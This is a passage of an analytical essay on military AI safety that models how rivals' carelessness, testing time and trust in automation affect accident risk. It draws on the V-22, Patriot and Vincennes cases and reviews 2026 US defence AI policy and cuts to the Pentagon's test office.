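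For catastrophes, the discount is no longer trivial over long periods. A 2 per cent yearly risk of B causing the same disaster compounds to about 33 per cent over twenty years, which matters if A is considering an expensive safety programme meant to last for decades.

### Costly safety and unequal rivals

When safety costs more than *pL*, reassurance is not enough. Suppose it costs each state 24. Both would be better off if both invested, since each has an expected loss of 28 when neither does. But if A invests, B can skip the investment and face an expected loss of only 20, and A can do the same if B invests. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by not investing, whatever the other does. A promise from B to invest would not help, because B would have a reason to break it.

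When B decides whether to invest in safety, it ignores the harm it does to A. B's safety is worth 20 to B and another 10 to a careful A, but B will not pay more than 20 for it. Within one country, a court could make B pay for A's losses, or a regulator could fine it. Kunreuther and Heal discuss both remedies and note that it can be hard to establish whose bag caused an explosion. No court or regulator could reliably impose these remedies on two rival states, which would also find it hard to establish who caused a loss.

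The two states' costs may also differ. If A already has test ranges and experienced engineers, safety might cost it only 15, while B, which lacks them, would pay 25. A then invests whatever B does, and B does not invest. A's total cost is 25 and B's is 20. If A gave B 6 towards its safety programme, B would find it worthwhile to invest, and A's total would fall to 21. This is the economic case for Danzig's proposal that the United States help its opponents control their systems. The numbers leave out any benefit A gets from B's failures. Unlike an airline, which has no reason to want a bomb on another airline's plane, A may be glad that B's air defences are unreliable, because they would also be unreliable in a war.

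### When more states can cause the accident

In the airline problem, adding more careless airlines barely changes whether an airline should invest in safety, because a bomb can destroy only one plane. With ten airlines and the same risks, an airline should still invest when the other nine are careless if safety costs less than about 18.1, which is almost the same limit as with two airlines.

In a computer network, by contrast, one infected machine can infect all the others, so every careless owner adds to everyone's danger. Under Kunreuther and Heal's formula for this case, the threshold for a careful owner among nine careless ones drops to about 7.7, and it approaches zero as the network grows, because an owner who expects to be infected anyway gains little from protecting the machine. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that incentives in AI safety can be structurally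 similar to those in information security, though the paper is about companies that build on one another's models, not about armies.

A stray missile is like the bomb because it comes down in one country, while a cyber system that spreads by itself is more like the virus. As more armed forces acquire such systems, a careful state might therefore have nearly as much reason as before to test its missiles, but somewhat less reason to secure its networks. That drop would be smaller than the formula suggests, because a country that has suffered one cyberattack can still be hurt by another.

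A rival's carelessness can give a state more reason to take care. Kunreuther and Heal contrast their airlines with vaccination against a disease that people catch only from one another. The fewer of a person's neighbours are vaccinated, the more the vaccine helps that person, and if all of them are, it doesn't help at all. Some military precautions work the same way. Training A's crews to recognise a malfunctioning drone is more useful the more often B's drones malfunction. So the answer to the third question depends on which precaution A is considering. A careless rival makes better testing of A's own software slightly less valuable, but makes better preparation for the rival's errors somewhat more valuable.

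### Whether the least careful state sets everyone's safety

A gloomier view is that A's extra care is wasted because safety is what economists call a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone gets only as much of it as the smallest contributor provides. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the example of a city wall whose defence depends on its lowest point. A family gains nothing by building its stretch higher than its neighbour's.

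The idea goes back to a 1983 article by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. His short correction to it, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), describes how two such parties behave. Each matches the other's contribution, up to the most it is willing to give. The party that gains least from safety relative to its cost therefore sets the level for both. Varian adds that such a system tends to become less reliable as more parties join, because the chance of including a very reluctant one goes up.

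If military AI worked like the wall, A's total risk in the first illustration would be 4 per cent, the larger of the two figures, instead of 5.92. A would gain by cutting its own risk to 2 per cent, but not by cutting it further until B improved too. If A tested its systems for two years and B tested for only a summer, most of A's testing would be wasted.

A state can reduce its risk of most military accidents whatever its rival does. A's air defences can shoot down A's own airliner regardless of what B's are doing, so every such accident that A prevents is a gain. A still gains when its rival is very careless. If A's own risk is 1 per cent and the risk from B is 30 per cent, A's total risk is 30.7 per cent, and perfect systems would lower it to 30. That reduction of 0.7 of a percentage point is 70 per cent of what A would have gained with no rival, and it is worth a great deal if the accident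 could kill a million people. It looks negligible next to the remaining 30 per cent, which is perhaps why the weakest link seems a natural description.

When several states hold the same secret, its security depends mostly on the state that protects it least. If two allies keep copies of the same targeting model, a thief needs only one and will look for the less protected copy, so spending more on the better-guarded one does little to help. An alliance that shares its models therefore has good reason to agree on a minimum standard of security and to check that each member meets it.

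Knowledge about safety works in almost the opposite way. If one state finds a reliable method of testing target-recognition software and publishes it, every state can use it. Economists call such knowledge a best-shot good, meaning that the best method available matters more than the average effort. It is also a public good, because one state's use leaves no less for the others and no state can keep the others from using what has been published. The danger is free-riding, since each state can wait for another to do the work. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, expect this to cause underinvestment in AI safety generally.

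Blomquist and colleagues also describe how a public good such as safety research could be funded without an agreement. A great power may gain so much from the good that it pays for it whatever other states do. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member a "privileged group". The United States, for example, has so many military AI projects that a better test method could repay its cost at home, even if China copied it for free. But the United States might not publish the method. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety measures also advance AI's capabilities, so a state that shares them may strengthen a rival. They add that a great power acting alone may intensify the race it hopes to make safer.

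### Shared faults, joint accidents and the value of speed

The calculations so far treat A's and B's accidents as independent. If both states use software with the same fault, their accidents will tend to happen together. In the extreme case, every B accident that harms A coincides with one of A's own. A's total risk is then 4 per cent, lower than the 5.92 per cent for independent accidents, because there are fewer separate occasions for harm. But the chance of both happening at once rises from 0.08 per cent to 2 per cent, and simultaneous false alarms are much more dangerous than two false alarms in different months.

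This kind of overlap also reduces what A gains by acting alone. If A made its own copy perfect and B did nothing, A's risk would fall from 4 to 2 per cent, a drop of only 2 points, compared with 3.92 points if the accidents were independent. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, the discount equals the loss times the chance that both accidents happen. That chance is *pq*, a small number, for independent accidents, but it can be as large as the smaller of the two risks for a shared fault. The reassuring result about rare accidents therefore depends on the two states' software being reasonably different.

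Neither *p* nor *q* covers accidents that need both sides' systems. Where either side can break a loop between A's drones and B's radars by holding back, restraint is another best-shot good. If B refuses to hold back, A has more reason to do so, since nobody else will. But each side would rather the other gave up the faster response. In Varian's version of the problem, only the party with the most to gain relative to what it gives up makes any effort, and the other relies on it. If the states misjudge which of them that is, each may wait for the other to act.

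The model's most serious omission is the value of speed. It gives safety a fixed cost, like that of a baggage scanner. For an army, much of the cost of testing is the time spent without the new system, and that cost depends on what the rival does. In the example with *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1 and *L* = 100, suppose testing costs A 15. That is below both thresholds, so A should test whatever B does. But suppose A's delay also causes a military disadvantage worth 5 if B fields its system untested. Testing then costs A 20 when B doesn't test, which is more than the 18 it is worth, so A should not test either. If B does test, A suffers no disadvantage from the delay, so testing still costs 15 and remains worthwhile.

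B's carelessness has changed A's decision by giving B a head start, not through B's accidents. The discount from B's accidents can never exceed the loss multiplied by the chance that both states have an accident, which is usually small, whereas the effect of the head start is limited only by how much A fears falling behind. The mere perception of a race, which *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* warned of, can have the same effect even if A is wrong about B. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, brings speed into the calculation with a prize for coming first. It also allows for risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk with a technology because it has become safer.

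## Why both early fielding and long testing carry risk

State A has to decide how long to test its new air defences, but rarely whether to test them at all. Because delay also carries risk, the safest choice usually lies somewhere between no testing and endless testing.

### Choosing how long to test

The figures in this illustration are invented. If A fields its system untested, it has a 16 per cent chance of a serious accident, and each six months of testing halves that chance. Each six months of delay also adds 3 percentage points to the chance that an enemy defeats A because A lacks the new system. The accident and the defeat would do A equal harm, so A can add the two chances and look for the testing period with the lowest total.

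| Months of testing | Accident risk | Risk from delay | Total | Total if delay costs double | Total if accidents count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 8 | 3 | 11 | **14** | 19 |
| 12 | 4 | 6 | **10** | 16 | 14 |
| 18 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 20 | **13** |
| 24 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 25 | 14 |

A should test for 12 months, which gives a total risk of 10 points. The first six months of testing remove 8 points of accident risk and add 3 points of risk from delay, and the next six remove 4 and add 3. Another six months would remove only 2 points and add 3, raising the total to 11.

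If A can stop testing on any day, the total risk after *t* months is *R* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) + *ct*, where *R* is the starting accident risk, *h* is the number of months it takes to halve that risk, and *c* is the risk each month of delay adds. The total is lowest when *t* = *h* × log₂(*R* ln 2 / *hc*). With these figures that is about 11.3 months, so planning in six-month steps raises the total very little.

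If a faster rival doubles the danger of delay, A's best choice is to test for only six months. Its total rises to 14, and it accepts an 8 per cent chance of an accident, twice what it would accept without the rival. But if A has overestimated the rival, it has doubled its accident risk for a total of 11 when it could have had 10.

Harm to other countries is a reason to test for longer. Suppose an accident would hurt a neighbour as badly as it hurts A. Counting both countries' losses doubles the weight of accidents, and the best choice becomes 18 months if the loss from delay stays at its original level, with a total loss of 13. If A counts only its own losses, it will stop testing at 12 months and leave the neighbour with twice the accident risk it would face after 18. If the rival is faster and A also counts the neighbour's losses, the two changes cancel out and the best choice is again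 12 months, but the total loss is 20.

Armed forces already accept many accidents in order to be ready for war. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 US service members between 2006 and 2020, and accidents of all kinds caused nearly a third of deaths in the services. Civilians in other countries, such as airline passengers, have not accepted that risk, which is one reason to count their deaths separately from the losses an army expects to suffer.

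In the model, testing keeps finding faults, but real trials cannot reveal failures in situations they do not include. If half of the starting risk is of this kind, 8 points remain however long A tests. The best testing time then falls to six months, with a total of 15 points. Poor tests are therefore a reason to test for less time, because a delay that finds nothing still adds 3 points. A would do better to improve its tests or to restrict what the system may do until it has more experience with it. The rival's speed is also fixed in the model, whereas in models of technology races each side can respond to the other.

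### Programmes that were both hasty and slow

The V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. It does not depend on machine learning, but its managers also had to choose between fielding it early and testing it for longer.

When a helicopter descends fast at low forward speed, its rotor can sink into its own disturbed air and lose lift, which pilots call a vortex ring state. In an ordinary helicopter this may end in a hard landing. But the V-22 has a rotor on each side, and if one loses lift before the other, the aircraft rolls over and dives. In April 2000 a V-22 crashed after entering a vortex ring state, killing 19 service members.

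The programme had planned to test the aircraft's handling under 103 sets of conditions, some meant to investigate vortex ring state. It cut the list to 49 to reduce costs and get back on schedule, and flew only 33, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001). *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes all 103 as tests of vortex ring state, which overstates how many tests of that hazard the programme skipped. Still, the 16 conditions left on the list but never flown involved heavy loads at 0, 40 and 80 knots. Vortex ring state occurs at low speed, so some of those flights might have been informative, though nobody can show that they would have prevented the crash.

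The Pentagon's test director later wrote that officials had known the V-22 might enter a vortex ring state but had not expected how the aircraft would then behave. The flight simulator did not reproduce the loss of control. Navy evaluators also found that the pilots' manual gave too little warning of the danger, which they blamed on the incomplete tests.

The pressure to cut tests came from funding rather than from an enemy. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* records the programme's manager saying that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing possible. GAO found the same incentive across many weapons programmes. A failed test made a programme look less attractive and exposed it to budget cuts, so managers had reason to put off difficult tests. Doing so reduced the risk to the programme's budget, which may have little to do with the risk of losing a war.

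Skipping tests did not bring the V-22 into service early, either. Its builders completed a prototype in 1988 and flew it a year later, but the military did not declare the aircraft ready for initial operations until 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service. After another fatal crash in December 2000, the programme stopped flying for 17 months. When flights resumed, testers prioritised rapid descents. Safety problems remained even after this long development. GAO has counted four fatal V-22 accidents since 2022, with 20 deaths, and found that the services had not established who was responsible for addressing known risks.

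The F-35 fighter had a similar history on a larger scale. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, said putting it into production years before its first test flight had been "acquisition malpractice". He exaggerated the timing. The first F-35 flew in December 2006, and the Pentagon began buying production aircraft in 2007, when most of the flight testing was still to come. Lockheed Martin had won the development contract in 2001, but the Marine Corps did not declare its first squadron ready until 2015, and the Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until March 2024.

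Both programmes spent a long time in development, but the model's accident risk falls only in months when engineers run useful tests and fix what they find. A programme can therefore carry the risks of both haste and delay, and its age is a poor guide to whether it has been tested enough.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air defence system can shoot down both aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode a person must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft share the sky with enemy missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, recalls that when the Army first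 fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage every step, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on it, but the Army reduced its crews' training and experience.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew, with about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. Operational tests of Patriot had already revealed this fault, but nobody had corrected it or added it to the crews' training. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. Its pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it, but nobody died.

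By then, commanders were keeping the launchers on standby to give people a chance to recheck a target, since the system could not fire until someone made the launchers ready. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and one fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot was killed.

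Hawley counts the two shootdowns among 11 engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gave the rate as 18 per cent and called it unacceptable. *Machine Failing* counts three incidents among 12, apparently by adding the F-16. But coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in the same period, so the two shootdowns amount to about one in every 20,000 flights. If shootdowns occurred at random at that rate, a trial with 3,000 friendly flights would have had about an 86 per cent chance of ending without a shootdown.

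Patriot, however, probably needed a known fault fixed more than it needed longer trials. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot had been in service for 19 years, and the panel was "puzzled" that the fault had never attracted enough support for a proper fix.

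Keeping Patriot out of the war until engineers had fixed that equipment would also have been risky. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused any damage. Nobody knows how many people the missiles would have killed if Patriot had not been there.

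After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews facing a ballistic missile often have too little time to ask, so in Hawley's view the order removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. In about two weeks, American forces had gone from trusting the system too readily to barely using it, although the system had hardly changed.

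Sources disagree about how far the crews' trust caused the shootdowns. Hawley blames naive trust and inadequate training, but says the crews did what the Army had taught them. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* suggests that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the loss of the Tornado, though other systems might have prevented it if they had worked. Even a sceptical crew might have fired, given a minute to decide and an unreliable identification system.

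Friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026. Four days later, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that some accounts blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot and others a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Because these early accounts conflicted, the incident is poor evidence about automation.

### Trusting a system too much or too little

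The testing model assumes that A knows how risky its system is. In practice, A acts on what its officers believe, and they can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how such beliefs might change as a technology matures. Horowitz, a political scientist, oversaw policy on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024.

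At first, people expect more of a technology than it can do. If a military fields it during this period, its operators are prone to automation bias and may stop looking for errors. Later, perhaps after accidents, trust falls while the technology keeps improving. Militaries then pass up tools that would help them, which Horowitz calls a trust gap. With enough experience, beliefs come to match performance, which he calls calibration.

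Horowitz's example of a trust gap is the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature technology when the war began, but leading Union generals preferred the familiar muzzle-loaders, which probably made their army less effective. For over-trust, he cites an experiment in which people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

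The testing illustration can be used to compare the effects of trusting a system too much and too little. Suppose A believes that its untested system has a 4 per cent accident risk when the real figure is 16. Testing will not seem worth the delay, so A will field the system at once and face a real total risk of 16 per cent. If A instead believes that the accident risk is 64 per cent, it will test for 24 months and face a real total risk of 13 per cent. The lowest possible total was 10 per cent, so too much trust adds 6 percentage points of risk and too little adds 3.

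With the faster rival, underconfidence becomes the more dangerous error. An overconfident A still fields at once, and its total of 16 is only 2 points above the lowest it could achieve. An underconfident A tests for 18 months, and its total of 20 is 6 points above the lowest. Two officers who agree about how people misjudge machines could therefore disagree about which misjudgement is more dangerous, because they disagree about how fast the rival is.

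Horowitz's stages are a conceptual model, and he notes that some technologies never go through a period of hype. He wrote mainly about nuclear forces, and there is little evidence yet of how militaries will use AI in them. The Patriot case shows that trust can collapse much faster than a technology matures. Horowitz allows for this with "adoption backsliding," in which early accidents turn a bureaucracy against the whole technology. Even an officer who cares only about speed therefore has a reason to test, since one bad accident could delay the system longer than testing would.

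It is not clear whether automation bias or aversion to algorithms is more common today. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes a study that found strong evidence of aversion rather than the widely feared automation bias, especially when a strike might cause a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested cadets at the US Military Academy for both errors. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the wider military. Cadets in an experiment also do not face the conditions the Patriot crews did, which a general described as almost 24 hours of boredom and then a minute of panic.

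Training can calibrate trust only if people find out when the machine was wrong. An officer can in principle check whether a vehicle the software labelled a tank really was one. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that the usual grounds for trust help least when a system produces plans or predictions. If a commander follows a recommended plan and loses, the plan may have been bad, or every other plan may have been worse, so a military could use planning software for years without learning how far to trust it.

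Perfect calibration may not be the right goal for every task. Horowitz suggests that a little too much doubt about a good missile-warning system could help guard against automation bias. But if the software is better than people at spotting false alarms, too much doubt could make a false alarm more dangerous.

### When better development improves both speed and safety

The trade-off between speed and safety is weaker when the same fault makes a system both unsafe and ineffective. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer had run for so long that a timing error spoiled its tracking. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but had not made it a priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for that long. Correcting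 the fault sooner would have made Patriot both safer and more effective.

Horowitz writes that "militaries want their systems to work", and that systems with major safety flaws do not work well. Fielding a system early gains less if it is unreliable. Suppose A's untested air defences would stop only half as many attacks as a good system. A would then lose 1.5 points instead of 3 by waiting six months, while the testing would still remove 8 points of accident risk.

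Some choices still involve a sacrifice. A battery that waits longer before firing will hit fewer friendly aircraft but let more missiles through. Testing can't remove that conflict, though better sensors can make it less severe. Patriot's automatic mode helped it stop Iraqi missiles but also contributed to its shooting down friendly aircraft, so switching that mode off would have exchanged one danger for the other.

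Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that much of the danger comes from how militaries buy software. They usually follow a waterfall model, in which officials fix the requirements first and contractors then design, build, test and deliver the system. Users have little say until the end, when major changes cost too much. Crews then receive confusing displays, and developers do not learn how crews will use the system. Faults may remain even after testers find them. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps, which found that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affected safety came in the early concept stage.

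Earlier scholars explained such accidents differently. Normal accident theory holds that complex systems whose parts are tightly linked will eventually fail in ways nobody can foresee. Research on high-reliability organisations finds that some crews, such as those on nuclear submarines, avoid disaster through experience and a culture of safety. Ding thinks that scholars who apply either approach to military software give too little attention to what happens before a crew receives the system. He tests his explanation on four American cases, including the Patriot shootdowns.

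In the deadliest case, the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The display gave an aircraft's altitude but not its rate of climb or descent, so operators had to compare readings and calculate it themselves. An engineer at RCA, the contractor, had pushed for such an indicator without success. He recalled that the Navy had discussed the software's requirements with the developers only once, in a meeting that lasted a few hours.

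More testing of the same kind might not have exposed the problem, because crews in tests at sea could work out roughly where and when mock attacks would come. The Navy's 153-page investigation never mentioned RCA, but it mentioned the ship's captain more than 70 times.

In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten American sailors died. The ship had touch-screen steering controls, and the crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. When the Navy modernised the system, it had not consulted its own experts on how people use machines. It surveyed crews after the collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

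Ding's fourth case is a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force used planning software from Kessel Run, its own software unit, to schedule flights that carried more than 120,000 people. Kessel Run developed its tools in short cycles with frequent reports from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, engineers made several fixes within 12 hours, rehearsing their changes while liaison officers talked to the users. By contrast, an earlier modernisation programme, whose contract Lockheed Martin won in 2006, still had little contact with users a decade after setting its requirements.

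If short cycles helped A find and fix faults twice as fast, its accident risk would halve every three months. In the original illustration, the best time to field the system would then be at nine months, with an accident risk of 2 per cent and a total of 6.5. A would field its system three months earlier than with 12 months of slower testing and have half the accident risk, a combination that no date in the original table achieves.

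Ding's evidence does not show that frequent releases would bring gains of that size. He chose accidents that other scholars had used to support their own explanations, which makes his test harder to pass, but he did not compare them with waterfall systems that never had a serious accident. The evidence that Kessel Run improved safety comes from one mission, and all four cases are American. A failure in Kessel Run's software might have launched an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it, which is dangerous but different from firing at an airliner. Ding accepts that releasing software continuously without first settling detailed requirements may be wrong for nuclear command and control.

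Frequent releases also create more versions to test. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert argue in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that new capabilities are arriving faster than a procurement system built around hardware can handle. Because correcting one fault in a learned model can worsen another, tests of last month's version are weaker evidence about how this month's will perform. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 began with a routine update. If A sends each release straight to every battery, it may spread new faults as quickly as it corrects old ones.

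A can get some of the benefit without taking that risk everywhere. It could first give a new version to a few batteries in an advisory role, with the old system still controlling the missiles, and compare the two on real air traffic. Crews would report problems while engineers could still change the design, and if the new software misidentified an airliner, it could not fire at it. But the border would not yet have the new system's full protection, so A would still have to decide when to let it fire.

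## The case for speed and the case for caution in defence policy

On 9 January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did so in a six-page memorandum issued as the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth gave no figures for either risk, and his ranking covered everything from office chatbots to software that helps choose targets.

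### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how closely a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. If he meant that, he was telling the forces to accept systems that sometimes pursue other goals. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reads the phrase this way in its account of a Navy strategy that repeats it. But officials also use "alignment" to mean agreement between offices on a plan, and Hegseth may have partly meant that. In a speech the same month, quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), he complained of committees that take months or years and gave the same ranking. The difference matters because a system that misreads its instructions keeps doing so after fielding, whereas a decision can end a disagreement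 between offices.

His orders are clearer, and set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and a first demonstration to users due within six months. One develops AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain, the steps between finding a target and striking it. Another is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. A third, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models.

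Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Any evaluation that takes longer would finish after people had started using the model. He also told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of areas with "blockers" to remove includes test and evaluation, and ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". That ending suggests that he saw testing as one of the obstacles, though he could have meant removing obstacles to testing.

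The department's AI office must report every month on how fast the projects deploy software. It must also measure how much people use each system and how the system affects missions, and future funding will depend mainly on those two measures. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review, so a commander who leaves AI out risks losing funding even if AI would not have helped.

Some safeguards remain. The board cannot waive operational tests that Congress requires, and Hegseth ordered criteria for "robust experimentation" and better simulation. He wrote nothing about human judgment in the use of force, but he did not cancel Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, which requires reviews to check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". However, he told the AI office to bring existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum, and guidance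 is much easier to change than law.

### How the policy developed by December

Later documents kept the emphasis on speed, though some added checks that Hegseth had left out. In April, the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* called on every leader to dismantle barriers. The same month, the military revised its doctrine for choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg saw the text and described it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a story carried by NDTV. The doctrine predicts that AI will start some actions while people monitor it, and says that fast wars and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, which is consistent with the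 doctrine because the doctrine describes future systems.

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era policy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting governance first to putting adoption first. That describes the priorities fairly, but Trump was more specific about safety than Hegseth had been. He required AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined robustness to include performance outside a system's intended conditions, where machine-learning systems are hardest to trust. He also ordered rigorous testing and gave agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for it. He gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear from public reporting whether Hegseth met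 it.

In July the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, signed a strategy that the Navy called a plan to "weaponize" data and AI. According to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026), he ordered the creation of an AI War Council by the end of 2026. The council will pre-authorise wartime changes to the rules on sharing data and deploying AI. Deciding in peacetime which rules to relax in war at least gives officials time to think. The Navy also wants to push decisions about risk "to the lowest level", according to Ocean News' *Navy Approves AI & Data Strategy to Strengthen Maritime Superiority*. An officer close to the fighting may know best what harm a delay would do there, but is less likely to know how the same software has failed elsewhere.

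The Pentagon kept some standards in place. Under rules that took effect in September, AI-written code must pass the same or similar review and security testing as code written by people, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve any change that AI makes to a safety-critical function.

Hegseth changed the incentives most directly in a memorandum on counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a revised version in November. According to the department's announcement, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, approving officials are to treat delay as an operational risk. An official who refuses a request must explain why in writing, but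 the announcement describes no similar duty for one who approves it. If nobody decides within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

That memorandum also stops the services from repeating a weapons safety review unless a material change to the system, its configuration or its use creates a new risk. This is sensible for a gun or a radar. But for a learned model that its supplier updates every month, the rule would save no time if officials treated every update as a material change, and would let new faults through if they treated none that way.

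By December Hegseth was reorganising the forces around the technology. He had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. The department now also has a Super Intelligence Office, whose mission, according to Soldier Systems (2026), is an "SI-First" military.

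### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Hegseth had reduced independent oversight of testing months before he wrote about AI. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee tests of major weapons and report on them to lawmakers. Operational tests are meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a watchdog group that criticised Hegseth's cuts to the office. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts in a memorandum of 27 May 2025.

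Hegseth's stated reasons for the cuts were cost and speed. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected to save 300 million dollars a year. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked him to reverse the decision, which she said would lead to service members' deaths (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The cuts affected oversight of ships and aircraft as well as software, so they were not specific to AI.

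A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results. The office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. It also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, for several reasons, according to GAO. Programmes per authorised civilian post still rose from about 3.0 to 3.8. Staff said that they had to oversee more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well, and that this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months because work on a support contract had stopped.

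This evidence is about the office's capacity, and it comes largely from people whose colleagues lost their jobs. It does not show how many weapons failed, which would be hard to count because there is no record of the faults an office misses. Hegseth's case has a similar gap, since the money saved does not show how many months of delay the office had caused.

### The case for speed

Besides Hegseth and Cao, the advocates of speed include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," he said in January, quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Their strongest argument concerns people who are already in danger. Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone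 capabilities*. If testers hold back a defence against drones, accident reports will not include the soldiers who die without it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a counter-drone system would prevent ten deaths a month but cause one, and that three months of testing would halve the deaths it causes. Waiting for the tests would mean 27 more deaths, and the tested system would then save an extra half a life a month, so it would need 54 months of war to make up the loss. But if the untested system would cause eight deaths a month, waiting would mean only six more deaths, and the tested system would make up the loss in six weeks by saving an extra four lives a month. This is a problem for Hegseth's ranking, which is meant to cover all military AI but would be right about the first system in any war shorter than several years and wrong about the second in any war longer than a few months.

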